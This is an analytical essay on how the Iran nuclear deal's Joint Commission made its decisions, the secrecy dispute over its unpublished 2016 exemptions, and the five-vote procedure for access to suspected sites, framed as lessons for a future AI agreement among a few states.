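# The Iran nuclear deal's Joint Commission and procurement channel, and what they offer an AI agreement among a few states

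## What the Joint Commission was and how it took decisions

Iran reached the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), better known as the Iran nuclear deal, with six countries and the European Union in Vienna on 14 July 2015. Diplomats call these seven parties the E3/EU+3: France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the E3); the EU, which takes part through its High Representative for foreign affairs; and China, Russia and the United States. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, most of them for 10 or 15 years, and the E3/EU+3 agreed to lift sanctions on Iran's banks, oil trade, shipping and much else.

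The Joint Commission, a committee of all eight participants, oversaw the deal. It met in confidence and decided almost everything by consensus, so Iran had a vote on questions about Iran. An AI agreement among a few states would probably have the same problem, since any state under suspicion would also be a member.

### What Iran gave and what it got

Most of the limits concern enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium. Reactor fuel needs only a few percent, while a bomb needs far more. Under the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), Iran would run at most 5,060 of its first-generation centrifuges at the Natanz plant for 10 years. For 15 years it would enrich to no more than 3.67 percent, hold no more than 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride (the gas that centrifuges spin) at that level, and keep its second plant, Fordow, free of nuclear material. It would also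 not reprocess spent fuel, which extracts plutonium, for 15 years. It would rebuild an unfinished reactor at Arak to a design that yields no weapon-grade plutonium in normal operation. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN system's nuclear inspectorate, could enter the Natanz buildings daily on request.

In exchange, the UN Security Council would end the provisions of seven earlier resolutions, the EU would terminate its nuclear-related economic and financial sanctions, and the United States would stop applying a listed set of its own sanctions. None of this relief took effect until the IAEA had verified that Iran had taken a list of required steps, and most of the sanctions were lifted on 16 January 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from International Agreements*. Iran was the only one of the eight participants to accept nuclear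 limits, and the others owed sanctions relief and some help with civil nuclear projects.

### Political commitments, and a resolution that binds in parts

Nobody signed the JCPOA, and it has no provisions for ratification. The US State Department explained this in a letter to a congressman, quoted in Weybrecht's *State Department Affirms That Iran Deal Is Only a Political Commitment* (2015). The department wrote that the deal was neither a treaty nor an executive agreement and reflected "political commitments". It added that the deal's success would depend on verification and on Iran knowing that the US could reimpose sanctions. The United Nations press summary *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015) describes the deal as "signed in Vienna", but the letter is better evidence on that point.

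Weybrecht attributes the deal's form to domestic politics. President Obama did not have the votes in Congress to change American sanctions law, so he used his existing legal power to waive sanctions. Some of those waivers lasted only 120 days and none more than a year, as the Congressional Research Service explains, so the United States had to keep renewing them to meet its side of the deal. A later president could simply stop renewing them. The deal also has no withdrawal clause, as the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Program and U.N. Sanctions Reimposition* (2025) points out, but the United States still left in May 2018.

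Six days after the political deal was reached in Vienna, the UN Security Council added a firmer text, *Resolution 2231* (2015), which it adopted unanimously on 20 July 2015, according to its own record. How far the resolution binds states depends on its wording. Every UN member must comply where the Council "decides, acting under Article 41" of the UN Charter. The Council used that formula to end the old sanctions, to set the terms on which they could return, and to control sales of sensitive goods to Iran. It used weaker words for the JCPOA as a whole, saying that it "endorses" the deal and "calls upon" states to support it.

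Lawyers never agreed on whether "calls upon" creates a legal obligation. The Congressional Research Service found that some read it as exhortation, some read it as an obligation, and others think the ambiguity is deliberate. John Bellinger, a former State Department legal adviser, told the Council on Foreign Relations that the phrase did not oblige the United States to carry out the deal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from the Iran Nuclear Deal*, some European officials held that the resolution had made voluntary promises binding. The non-binding reading looks stronger, because the drafters used the binding formula repeatedly elsewhere in the same document and left it out here.

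The Joint Commission's recommendations on sales to Iran had legal effect because the Security Council decided to treat them as approved unless it voted to reject them. On the narrower reading, everything else the commission agreed depended on its members' good faith.

### Who established facts, who judged plans, who held the sanctions

The deal divided its supervision among the IAEA, the Joint Commission and the Security Council, and their roles are easy to confuse.

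The UN Security Council asked the IAEA's Director General to verify Iran's nuclear commitments for as long as they lasted, and to report regularly, as well as whenever he had reasonable grounds for concern. A paper from INSS, an Israeli security institute, attributed this broad authority partly to the IAEA's reputation for professionalism, and warned that institutions can change over the life of so long a deal.

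The Joint Commission dealt with questions that measurements alone could not settle: whether a planned activity fit the deal, what an unclear term meant, and whether a participant had kept its commitments. The Security Council controlled the UN sanctions, and the EU and the United States each controlled their own.

The lifting of sanctions in January 2016 is an example of this division. The Security Council had decided in advance that its old resolutions would lapse when it received an IAEA report confirming Iran's first steps. The commission had no vote on this, so neither Iran nor its critics could bargain there over whether the steps were complete.

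The preamble of the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* gives the IAEA the task of monitoring and verifying the nuclear measures, and the commission had no inspectors of its own to send into a nuclear site. Iran could therefore vote on what a finding meant for the deal, but not on the finding itself. *Non-Compliance and Nuclear Disarmament*, a scholarly chapter on the deal, blurs this distinction by presenting the commission as the focal point for fact-finding as well as compliance. This is partly understandable, since the preamble's preceding clause gives the commission the task to "monitor the implementation" of the deal.

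### Members, meetings and secrecy

The commission's rules fill a few pages of *Annex IV* to the deal, published by the European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service. Each of the eight participants, which are Iran, the six powers and the EU, has one vote. The annex describes the EU's High Representative as joining the six powers rather than as a separate party, but its rule on access to suspected sites counts "8 members", which must include the EU because there are only seven states. Seven participants remained after the United States left, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's guide to the dispute procedure.

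The High Representative, or a delegate, also serves as Coordinator. The Coordinator convenes meetings, circulates notifications from one participant to the others, and runs the working groups on procurement and on sanctions relief. The role also involved duties outside the Commission, such as briefing the UN Security Council, which the head of the EU's delegation in New York did on the High Representative's behalf in July 2016. The Coordinator cannot decide anything alone. The EU ordinarily has a vote, but not on sales to Iran, which the seven states decide. Annex IV provides for no permanent secretariat or common budget, and each participant covers its own costs.

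The Joint Commission meets quarterly in New York, Vienna or Geneva. Any participant can request an extra meeting, which the Coordinator must hold within a week. If the participant considers the matter urgent, the limit is three calendar days, and no majority has to agree that it is urgent.

The early record suggests that the members kept to the timetable. According to *Non-Compliance and Nuclear Disarmament*, the commission first met on 19 October 2015, to discuss the Arak reactor and preparations for lifting sanctions, and held its seventh meeting on 25 April 2017, an average of one meeting every three months. Senior officials normally attended, as Iran Watch's *The JCPOA Dispute Mechanism* notes, while foreign ministers were to meet at least every two years to review progress.

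The Joint Commission decides by consensus unless Annex IV provides otherwise. The only exception is access to suspected sites, where five votes are enough. *Lessons from the JCPOA for the ME WMDFZ*, a study of what the deal offers a proposed Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction, incorrectly refers to "some issues" decided by majority. Any participant may ask for a recorded vote, but the record goes only to the other participants.

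Under section 3.4, "the work of the Joint Commission is confidential". Participants may share it among themselves and with any observers they have invited. Sales to Iran come under the UN's own confidentiality procedure instead. The commission needs consensus to publish its work or to invite an observer. One participant could therefore keep a decision out of public view even if the other seven wanted it known.

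### Sixteen functions, four kinds of business

Annex IV gives the commission sixteen functions, and ten of them concern Iran's technical programme. Under seven of those ten, Iran needs the commission's approval before it may act. Under the other three, the commission receives information about work at Fordow and supports assistance to Iran's fuel makers.

Under Annex I of the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, for example, Iran may freely model new centrifuge designs on computers, including at universities. But within the first 10 years, it must make a full presentation to the commission and obtain its approval before building a prototype for mechanical testing. Iran also needs the commission's approval for large shielded cells for handling radioactive material, exports of enrichment technology, and certain high-speed cameras, which have ordinary uses but can also help in developing a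 nuclear explosive.

The commission also reviewed transfers to Iran from abroad. A state that wanted to sell Iran a reactor component, for example, had to submit the sale to one of the commission's working groups for review, and the Security Council then made the final decision.

In sanctions complaints, by contrast, Iran is the aggrieved party. If Iran believes that a measure still in force in a European country is holding back the relief it was promised, it first consults that country's government. If they cannot settle the issue, Iran or any other participant may take it to the working group on sanctions, which has 30 working days to try to resolve it. After that, any participant may bring it to the full commission.

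The most serious matters are complaints of non-performance, in which one participant believes that another has broken its commitments. A European participant might complain, for example, that Iran held more than its 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. The commission reviews the complaint under the timed procedure in paragraph 36 of the JCPOA. Advice on access to suspected sites belongs in this group because it also starts with a suspicion.

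Under its two remaining functions, the commission may adopt and change its own procedures and "provide guidance on other implementation matters". The second is open-ended and comes close to interpretation, although that word does not appear in the list.

### Consensus when the suspect has a vote

Annex IV does not define consensus. In ordinary diplomatic usage, it means that no participant objects, which seems to give Iran a veto over its own supervision. How much power this gave Iran depended on what happened when the commission failed to agree, and that varied with the type of decision.

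The consensus rule did not help Iran advance its technical plans, because they were prohibited unless the commission approved them. Any other participant could block them. If the United States alone objected to a new centrifuge, Iran could not build the prototype, even if Russia and China supported it. The drafters softened this in one case. The commission was to aim to finish its review of the final Arak design within three months, and if it did not, Iran could open a dispute, though the delay did not count as approval.

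If Iran was accused of not meeting its commitments, it could deny the accusation, and no majority in the commission could overrule it. But Iran could not delay the complaint on its own, because the commission had 15 days to resolve it and could extend that period only by consensus. A complainant still dissatisfied after the remaining steps could stop performing its own commitments, notify the Security Council, or do both, and a notification could bring back the old UN sanctions. Iran, in turn, had declared in the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* that it would treat renewed sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments.

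Iran's vote mattered most when the commission interpreted the text. The commission could clarify an ambiguous limit only in terms that Iran accepted; otherwise, each government kept its own reading. The United States likewise had a vote when Iran complained that an American sanction was blocking relief it was due, and without American agreement the sanction stayed in place. Any agreed clarification therefore had to be acceptable to both Iran and the United States, and the confidentiality clause allowed them to reach it out of sight of their parliaments.

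## The unpublished decisions of 2016 and the dispute over secrecy

The Joint Commission agreed several clarifications of this kind in the weeks before sanctions relief began on 16 January 2016, which diplomats call Implementation Day. Iran had met most of its conditions by then, but it still had some uranium, heavy water and laboratory equipment that did not fit the limits as written. The commission decided how to treat each but did not publish its decisions for almost a year.

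In most of these decisions the commission relied on the last and vaguest of its sixteen functions, guidance on "other implementation matters". It called the result "a common understanding of the scope of the relevant commitments", thereby claiming to be explaining the deal. Critics thought it was loosening the deal in Iran's favour, and for some of the decisions their criticism had merit.

### Which uranium counted towards the 300 kilograms

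The deal's 300-kilogram limit applies to uranium hexafluoride "or the equivalent in different chemical forms". Iran had to sell any excess abroad or dilute it to the level of natural uranium. Read literally, the limit covers enriched uranium in every chemical form, including residues. At the time of the deal, Iran had more than 100 kilograms of liquid or solid waste containing low-enriched uranium, according to an Associated Press report in Asharq Al-Awsat.

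RFE/RL's *Iran, World Powers Release Restricted Nuclear Documents* (2016) reported that the commission declared the uranium in this waste "unrecoverable" and left it out of the count. In return, Iran promised not to build a facility to recover it. The waste included solids, liquids and sludge, according to *JCPOA Exemptions Revealed* (2016), a report by Albright and Stricker for the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group. A senior official told them that Iran would have been over the limit if the waste had counted.

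The amount of uranium this involved is uncertain. The Associated Press figure seems to be the weight of the waste, which is more than the weight of the uranium in it. Albright and Stricker wrote in a follow-up, *In Response to Reactions over our JCPOA Exemptions Paper*, that a former IAEA official with direct experience of Iran's waste thought the uranium alone could exceed 100 kilograms. That would be around one percent of the 16,000 kilograms Iran had produced. One percent is 160 kilograms, more than half of the allowance, though they called the estimate preliminary.

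More uranium was stuck inside Iran's Enriched UO2 Powder Plant, which had turned the hexafluoride gas into uranium oxide and was mothballed under the deal. Almost all of the oxide went abroad, but Albright and Stricker estimated that roughly 100 to 200 kilograms remained in the pipes and tanks. In 2015, American officials had told Albright and Stricker's institute that they fully expected Iran to empty the plant. This uranium did count towards the limit, so in July 2016 the commission set up a technical working group to decide what to do about it.

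The Joint Commission's decision of 10 January 2017 set out a cleaning procedure. Iran would feed depleted uranium, which contains less uranium-235 than natural uranium, through two parts of the plant until the material coming out was no richer than natural uranium. Once the IAEA had verified this, whatever remained in the equipment would be considered unrecoverable. Iran also had to dilute any enriched material that came out. The uranium stayed out of the count during cleaning, for up to 120 days. Iran could not build or run a plant to recover the uranium until January 2031.

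Albright considered this an improvement on the waste decision, which had not required Iran to dilute anything. But in *Comment on New Joint Commission Decision to Address Iran's Hold Up Material*, he was also puzzled by the ban on recovery plants. The ban would be unnecessary if the cleaning worked properly, so the commission presumably expected some lumps of enriched uranium to survive. The commission had also allowed Iran to repeat the procedure if it put more enriched uranium through the plant, and Albright wondered whether Iran planned to restart the plant.

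He told the Weekly Standard, a magazine critical of the deal, that he had a more basic objection to the word "unrecoverable" (Lifhits, 2016, *U.N. Agency Publishes Secret Iran Deal Docs On Exemptions Obama Admin Dismissed*). If the uranium was unrecoverable only because Iran had promised not to build a recovery plant, a government racing for a bomb would build one in secret. He was right about the word, but this is a weaker objection to the decision, since every limit in the deal depended on promises that Iran could break. The important questions were how much uranium Iran could extract from the waste and how quickly, and outsiders had no official figures for either when they began to argue about the decision.

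Iran also had uranium enriched to nearly 20 percent, much closer to weapons grade, which it used as fuel for the Tehran Research Reactor. The deal required all of it to be in fuel elements, but some was still in half-finished plates. Under the Joint Commission's decision of 24 December 2015, Iran would send the plates abroad and get them back in batches of at most 5 kilograms. Iran could receive each new batch only after the IAEA had verified that it had made the previous one into finished fuel or targets and irradiated them. The fuel had to give off at least 1 rem per hour at one metre, which makes it dangerous to handle and so harder to divert.

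The same decision made one of Iran's commitments stricter. Iran had promised not to build facilities for turning fuel plates or scrap back into gas, and the commission specified that this ruled out even a single component of a recovery line. Albright and Stricker also reported that the commission had made a concession on the near-20-percent material by treating a quantity of "lab contaminant" as unrecoverable. They did not know the amount or why the commission thought Iran could not recover it.

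### Nineteen hot cells above the size limit

A hot cell is a shielded chamber in which technicians handle highly radioactive material. Iran uses hot cells to produce medical isotopes, but a large one can also be used to separate plutonium from spent fuel. The deal therefore bars Iran for 15 years from having hot cells of 6 cubic metres or more without the Joint Commission's approval. Iran already had nineteen of that size and asked to keep them. The commission approved all nineteen in a decision of 14 January 2016.

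| Location | Cells | Volume of each | Combined volume, if connected | Permitted uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tehran Research Reactor | 2, separate | 16.1 m³ | | Isotopes; non-destructive examination of irradiated material |
| Tehran radio-medicine complex | 3, connected | 46.6 m³ | 139.7 m³ | Isotopes; non-destructive examination of irradiated material |
| Tehran radio-medicine complex | 6, connected | 11.5 m³ | 69.1 m³ | Isotopes only |
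| Karaj radio-medicine complex | 8, connected | 9.2 m³ | 73.4 m³ | Isotopes only |

The volumes can be calculated from the dimensions in the decision. The deal's definition of a hot cell includes "interconnected cells", so the three large cells in Tehran arguably count as a single hot cell with more than 23 times the permitted volume.

The decision to allow larger hot cells surprised Albright and Stricker most. Yet it has the firmest basis in the text, since the drafters had expressly allowed larger cells if the commission agreed, though they set no standard for giving that approval. The commission added its own conditions, restricting the cells to the listed uses and making its approval subject to continuing IAEA verification.

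### Surplus heavy water in Oman

Heavy water contains a heavier form of hydrogen, and reactors that use it can run on unenriched uranium and produce plutonium. The deal let Iran keep 130 tonnes of heavy water and required it to export the rest. Iran had more than the limit and no buyer for the excess.

In a decision of 14 January 2016, the Joint Commission let Iran send its surplus heavy water abroad before it had found a buyer. The water would stay outside Iran under IAEA verification "in anticipation of the expeditious sale and delivery to international buyers". The commission set no deadline for a sale and no limit on how much Iran could store abroad. Iran stored its surplus in Oman, where it still controlled the water, according to Albright and Stricker. The US Department of Energy bought 32 tonnes of it.

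They called this a loophole. Whether it was one depends on the purpose of the limit. Storing heavy water in a tank in Oman kept it away from Iran's reactors, but didn't limit how much Iran owned or discourage production. The plant at Arak was soon producing more than 25 tonnes a year instead of the expected 16, and 25 tonnes is almost a fifth of the whole allowance. A reviewer of their report asked whether Iran could use the precedent to store enriched uranium abroad without a buyer, which would be much more serious.

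### Measuring what a centrifuge can do

The deal limits Iran's centrifuges by number and type, such as the first-generation IR-1s at Natanz. Some types enrich more than others, a difference engineers measure in separative work units (SWU). A count of machines therefore limits Iran's capacity only if the participants agree on what each type can do. Without an agreed method, Iran and the United States could have used their own figures and reached different conclusions about Iran's capacity.

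The commission adopted a procedure for three centrifuge types, the IR-1, IR-2m and IR-4. *Iran publishes Joint Commission of the JCPOA resolutions* (2016), from the state news agency IRNA, gives its title as "procedure to determine the SWU attribution". This is probably the procedure that the IAEA (2016) mentioned on Implementation Day, when it reported that Iran and the other participants had agreed how to measure the performance of the same three types. Iran had described eight types to the IAEA.

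Critics paid little attention to this decision, and the Washington Institute's *More Information Is Needed to Evaluate Implementation of the Iran Nuclear Deal* does not list it among the concessions. This is probably because the decision gave Iran a method of measurement rather than extra material or equipment.

### From leak to publication

In a report published on 1 September 2016, Albright and Stricker wrote that the commission had "secretly exempted" Iran from several limits, and that without these decisions some Iranian facilities would have been in breach on Implementation Day. Their sources were unnamed officials from governments involved in the negotiations, and Reuters could not independently verify the claims (*US, others agreed secret exemptions for Iran*, 2016). Albright was a former UN weapons inspector, and the institute had taken no position on whether governments should carry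 out the deal.

On Implementation Day, the Obama administration had told Congress about the main decisions, but in confidence, so members could not discuss them with outside experts.

The State Department answered the same day. Its spokesman, John Kirby, denied that anyone had loosened the 300-kilogram limit or that Iran had ever exceeded it (quoted in Iran Watch, *State Department Spokesperson John Kirby Addresses ISIS Report on JCPOA Exemptions*, 2016). He pointed out that the deal itself made the commission's work confidential, and said the limit applied to "usable" low-enriched uranium (State Department transcript, 2016). Bradley Klapper of the Associated Press objected that the word was not in the agreement and asked how anyone could check which uranium was usable.

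Klapper was right about the wording. The deal excludes fuel that Iran makes in future from the limit if a technical working group agrees that Iran cannot readily turn it back into gas. The drafters had therefore considered uranium that is hard to convert back, but they wrote no such exclusion for waste that already existed. The commission added one. That may well have been sensible, but Kirby's denial made sense only to someone who already accepted the commission's reading, which was still confidential.

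The papers came out less than four months later. On 21 December the EU's diplomatic service sent eight of them to the IAEA on behalf of Federica Mogherini, the High Representative, and the agency circulated them two days later as *Communication dated 21 December 2016 to the Agency* (2016). Iran's foreign ministry put seven documents on its website the same day. Besides the technical decisions, they included the Joint Commission's *Practical Arrangements for the Working Group on Implementation of Sanctions Lifting* (2016), dated 22 April. The Washington Institute was therefore wrong to think that the commission had adopted all the papers before Implementation Day.

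Publication needed consensus, so neither Iran nor the United States can have objected, though they probably had different reasons for agreeing. IRNA wrote that Iran wanted to prevent "baseless reports" in the Western media. Mogherini's office described the papers as "merely providing clarifications". Lifhits mentioned recent reports that the incoming Trump administration intended to release them anyway. If those reports were right, the Obama administration had little to gain by waiting.

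The commission adopted the decision on the powder plant on 10 January 2017, the EU sent it to the IAEA the next day, and the agency published it on 12 January, according to the IAEA record. The fuel-plate decision, by contrast, had stayed confidential for a year.

### Whether the commission needed secrecy

One argument for confidentiality is that it protects sensitive information. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) made this point about an earlier Joint Commission, which Iran and the six powers set up under their interim deal. Iran was about to give the IAEA its plans for nuclear facilities and a description of every building on its nuclear sites. Carnegie argued that if the agency was going to work closely with the commission, the two would need to agree on how to protect the information they shared. A country with reason to fear sabotage or attack will not hand over such details if it expects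 them to be published.

This is a good reason to keep inspection data private, but it does little to justify keeping these decisions secret. A government can publish a method of measurement without publishing the measurements. The heavy-water decision has one operative paragraph and no design information. The hot-cell decision gives dimensions and locations, which Iran was willing to publish. The case for secrecy was strongest for the centrifuge procedure, but Iran released that too.

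Commercial secrets were not much of an obstacle either. Iran sent its fuel plates abroad in exchange for natural uranium, and the commission's text refers only to "an agreed amount", with no price and no named partner. It managed to describe the decision while leaving out the terms of trade. (Proposals to sell goods to Iran contain far more commercial detail, and they came under separate UN rules.)

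The other argument is that governments need privacy to settle awkward technical questions. In December 2015 the participants had a few weeks to deal with leftover waste and oversized equipment before sanctions relief could begin. If they had negotiated in public, opponents in Tehran and Washington could have treated each adjustment as a surrender. Some experts told Albright and Stricker that Iran might walk away from the deal if such matters became public. Others said secrecy was routine in arms control.

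That argument justifies private meetings, but governments can negotiate in private and still publish what they agree. The powder-plant decision is the best evidence available. The participants worked on it in private for about six months, released the text within two days, and set stricter terms than they had for the waste. Publication did not prevent agreement in this one case, but by January 2017 the participants also had a hostile new American administration to consider.

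Iran's threat to leave is harder to assess. Iran stayed in the deal after the September leak and the December release, so it could clearly tolerate later publication. Nobody outside the commission can know whether it would have accepted the same terms in January 2016 if it had expected them to be published that week.

### What secrecy cost

The strongest complaint about secrecy was that outsiders could not tell whether the commission was interpreting the deal or making concessions. In September 2016, the public knew most of the commission's decisions only as "exemptions." The texts, now available, show that the decisions differed. The deal already provided for approval of large hot cells. The heavy-water decision settled an ambiguity about exports without a buyer. The waste decision added an exclusion that was not in the deal, while part of the fuel-plate decision made the deal stricter.

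Secrecy also made the IAEA's reports harder to interpret. On 8 September 2016, a week after the leak, the agency reported that Iran had not exceeded its limits on enriched uranium or heavy water, according to The Iran Primer's *UN: Iran Complying with Nuclear Deal*. Whether Iran was under the 300-kilogram limit on enriched uranium depended on what counted towards it, and the commission had not published that. The agency had also stopped reporting the size of Iran's low-enriched uranium stock, as the Washington Institute complained. Its first report after Implementation Day was only seven pages, according to Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Veil*.

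Some of the suspicion was avoidable. Albright and Stricker had asked whether the IAEA regularly inspected the large hot cells. The decision partly answers their question. The commission made verification a condition of approval and noted that five of the cells had already operated under IAEA monitoring. It made no such statement about the other fourteen, so a narrower concern remained. The administration could have narrowed the argument in September if the commission had let it publish a single page.

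It is less clear whether secrecy also reduced domestic support for the deal. The leak helped the deal's opponents. An unnamed source who worked with Congress told Lifhits that the administration had been "secretly rewriting" the deal "to let Iran cheat". But that source was unlikely to have supported the deal before, and Albright and Stricker found that people mostly reacted according to what they already thought of it. The Washington Institute made a stronger criticism. It accepted that the concessions could be called minor and justifiable, but argued that putting them in undisclosed documents made them look suspicious even if they were not. The Obama administration had also promised unusual transparency, which made the secrecy harder to defend.

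The critics proposed using the consensus rule to force a change. Albright and Stricker wanted the United States to refuse any further exemption unless the other participants agreed to publish it with its reasons, and the Washington Institute suggested blocking future decisions until the commission became more open. This could have worked without amending the deal, but it would have been risky. Blocking all decisions would also have blocked useful ones, such as the cleaning of the powder plant, and Iran could have responded by blocking decisions that the others wanted.

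### What outsiders still cannot know

The IAEA (2021) counted nine documents that it had shared with its members in December 2016 and January 2017. The commission had certainly decided more than that. It had to approve Iran's plans on seven subjects, and the Washington Institute wrote that informed observers knew of many other decisions. Outsiders could not see what the commission had refused, either. Albright and Stricker, for example, heard that Iran wanted more large hot cells but could not find out whether the commission agreed.

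The published texts also do not record who proposed each condition, who resisted it or what anyone received in return. Albright guessed that the terms were stricter because someone had objected to letting Iran keep recoverable uranium in the powder plant.

It is hard to establish even whether Iran exceeded the deal's uranium limit. Vladimir Voronkov, Russia's ambassador to the international organisations in Vienna, told the news agency TASS in July 2016 that the uranium found in Iran's pipes and other equipment "exceeds the allowed limit of 300 kilograms". Less than two months later, Kirby insisted that Iran had never crossed the limit. Voronkov may have been imprecise, or the commission may have agreed to leave the material out of the total while the working group studied it. Albright and Stricker raised the second possibility but could not confirm it.

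For most meetings, outsiders have had to rely on official statements, participants and leaks. After the January 2017 meeting, the EEAS's *Press release on behalf of the Joint Commission of the JCPOA* (2017) reported that all sides had reaffirmed their commitment, and it recorded an American assurance about sanctions. Iran's chief delegate, Abbas Araghchi, gave more detail after the September 2016 meeting. According to the Arms Control Association's *The P5+1 and Iran Nuclear Deal Alert, September 30*, he said the agenda included the Arak reactor, research with Russia at Fordow, heavy-water sales and sanctions relief, though he had good reason to stress the subjects that mattered to Iran. The commission had not yet announced anything when press reports in January 2017 said it was about to let Iran import 130 tonnes of natural uranium from Russia.

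## Access to suspected sites, the one question decided by five votes

All of the commission's decisions in 2016 needed Iran's consent, but a decision on access to a suspected site would not have. If IAEA inspectors wanted to see a place that Iran had not declared as nuclear, such as a building on a military base, and Iran refused, any five of the eight participants could decide what Iran should do. This rule is in Section Q of Annex I to the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (paragraphs 74 to 78) and was to last 15 years.

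The IAEA already had a right to visit such places under the Additional Protocol, a supplement to a country's ordinary inspection agreement with the agency. The protocol lets inspectors request access with as little as 24 hours' notice, and Iran had promised to apply it. But the protocol has no immediate penalty for refusing access, and Iran had often refused, as Albright (2015) told the US Senate in *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)*. Section Q left the protocol in place and added a deadline and a vote.

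### From suspicion to access in 24 days

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| No limit | The IAEA tells Iran why an undeclared location concerns it and asks for clarification |
| Day 0 | If Iran's answers do not resolve the concern, the IAEA requests access |
| By day 14 | Iran and the IAEA agree on access or on another way to resolve the concern |
| By day 21 | If they cannot agree, the commission consults with Iran and advises on the "necessary means" |
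| By day 24 | Iran carries out those means |

Only the IAEA can start this process, as INSS noted, so a government that suspects a site must first persuade the agency. The agency must then give Iran its reasons in writing, along with relevant information. It may not use a request to interfere with Iran's military activities, but Section Q does not exempt military sites. The commission's seven days include the three that *JCPOA Annex IV* allows for calling an urgent meeting, which could leave four for discussion.

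Senator Bob Corker, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, objected in The New York Times' *Provision in Iran Accord Is Challenged by Some Nuclear Experts* (2015) that Iran would have more than 24 days' warning, because the IAEA must explain its suspicions before it asks for access. The Hudson Institute's *Iran Inspections in 24 Days* also argued that the 24-day count starts late. They were right, since Iran has no deadline for answering the IAEA's first questions. Paragraph 78 also sets no limit on how long the IAEA may spend trying an alternative to access that it has accepted and that then fails. The IAEA could avoid this delay by rejecting the alternative.

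### Whether the commission's advice was binding

Under paragraph 78, the commission's members "would advise" on the means, as the Carnegie Endowment pointed out. This is weaker than *Verification Under the Iran Deal*, by the American advocacy group NIAC, suggests when it calls the commission's decisions on access binding. The Hudson Institute expected Iran to claim that consulting the commission did not oblige it to do anything. But the same paragraph ends with Iran carrying out the necessary means within three days. The most natural reading is that Iran promised to follow the advice, and that this promise was political, like the rest of the deal.

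The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Delayed Inspections* observed that the commission could also advise something less than a visit. Section Q does not define "necessary means", so five members could in principle have advised only documents or interviews. The IAEA would still have had its separate rights under Iran's inspection agreement, which Section Q expressly did not change.

Section Q has no step that sends the matter to the UN Security Council if Iran refuses access after losing a vote, although the New York Times wrote that it would go there. A participant would first have had to file a complaint of non-performance, which has its own timetable. Iran could therefore have refused access beyond the 24-day limit by defying the vote.

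### Five votes out of eight, then five out of seven

France, Germany, the United Kingdom, the EU and the United States each had one vote, which together made exactly the five needed for a decision on access. Iran, Russia and China had the other three, so even voting together they could not block a decision if the other five agreed.

However, if Iran, Russia and China all withheld their support, the proposal needed the votes of all five Western members, and any one of them could defeat it. Annex IV requires five affirmative votes and sets no quorum, so a member could not stop a vote by staying away, but its absence had the same effect as a vote against.

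After the United States left, access still required five votes, although only seven members remained. The E3 and the EU had four votes and needed one more from Russia, China or Iran. Russia and China could now block access, which they could not do before, but only if both sided with Iran.

This was because the rule fixed the number of votes at five, which is a simple majority of eight members but one more than a simple majority of seven. If the drafters had written "a majority" instead, the Europeans could still have decided access questions by themselves. Anyone drafting a similar rule for an AI agreement could easily avoid the problem.

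### Whether Iran could clean a site in 24 days

According to Albright, the 24 days were a compromise between Iran's demand for three months and other negotiators' demand for a few days at most. Critics said 24 days gave Iran time to remove evidence. US Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz, who had helped negotiate the deal, replied that inspectors could find microscopic traces of nuclear material even after a clean-up (Moniz (2015), in *Testimony before the Senate Foreign Affairs Committee*).

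*Environmental Sampling in Iran* (Rauf, 2016), by a former head of verification policy at the IAEA, explained how inspectors test a site for traces of nuclear material. They wipe small squares of fabric over walls, drains and equipment and seal them in bags. A laboratory near Vienna relabels the samples so that other analysts will not know where they came from, and sends sets to two or three laboratories picked at random from a network of 18. Their instruments can detect nanograms (billionths of a gram) of nuclear material, and all the results must match. Rauf concluded that no state could be confident of removing every trace of nuclear material from a place where it had used some.

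Both sides seem to have cited the same case. In February 2003 the IAEA asked to visit a site in Tehran, and Iran delayed for six months while it removed evidence. Inspectors still found signs of nuclear work, which Moniz considered proof that 24 days would not be enough to hide it. But Olli Heinonen, a former deputy director of the IAEA, told The New York Times that the parts of Kalaye Electric, a centrifuge workshop, that Iran had renovated showed no trace of enrichment, and that the uranium was in parts it had left alone. Albright said Iran had forgotten to replace a ventilation duct. He thought Iran had learned from this mistake and could design a future site for quick removal.

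Two other sites are harder to interpret. At Lavizan-Shian, where Iran had allegedly housed a military nuclear programme, it spent many months demolishing the buildings and scraping away the earth. The IAEA found no nuclear material, but there may have been no uranium to find. At the Parchin military site, Iran demolished buildings and paved over ground near a building where it was suspected of weapons-related explosives work. FDD (2016), a Washington think tank critical of the deal, reported that samples taken in 2015 contained two particles of natural uranium and no explosive compounds. The uranium had apparently survived years of alterations, but two particles were too few to show what Iran had done there.

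The sharpest technical disagreement was over whether Iran could secretly make uranium parts for a weapon. Heinonen thought it could, by working on a small scale. Kelley (2016), in *Cutting Through the Fog on 'Possible Military Dimensions' to Iran's Nuclear Programme*, argued that people who believed this did not understand the work. Technicians turn uranium gas into a solid and heat it with magnesium to make metal. They then melt and cast the metal in a vacuum furnace and cut it on lathes, which can turn a fifth or more of it into chips. Every step contaminates equipment or creates scrap, and workers carry particles into showers and laundries, where inspectors can sample the drains. A government would also practise for years with natural or depleted uranium, which leaves traces too.

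Kelley makes a strong case that a serious weapons programme could not hide this work in 24 days, though his main example is less convincing. Iraq built a plant of about 5,000 square metres at Al Atheer but had not yet brought in any uranium when inspectors arrived in 1991. The plant shows how large such an operation can be, but not whether uranium traces would survive a clean-up.

There was much more agreement about work without nuclear material. In *Parsing the Iran Deal*, Perkovich, Hibbs and colleagues (2015) thought it extremely unlikely in most cases that Iran could hide work with nuclear material in 24 days, but accepted that it might remove evidence of tests on detonation systems. Even an Energy Department official who defended the deal told The New York Times that Iran might conceal early work on explosive triggers. The official added that later tests would spread uranium widely,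 and Albright also thought explosive tests with natural uranium would be hard to hide.

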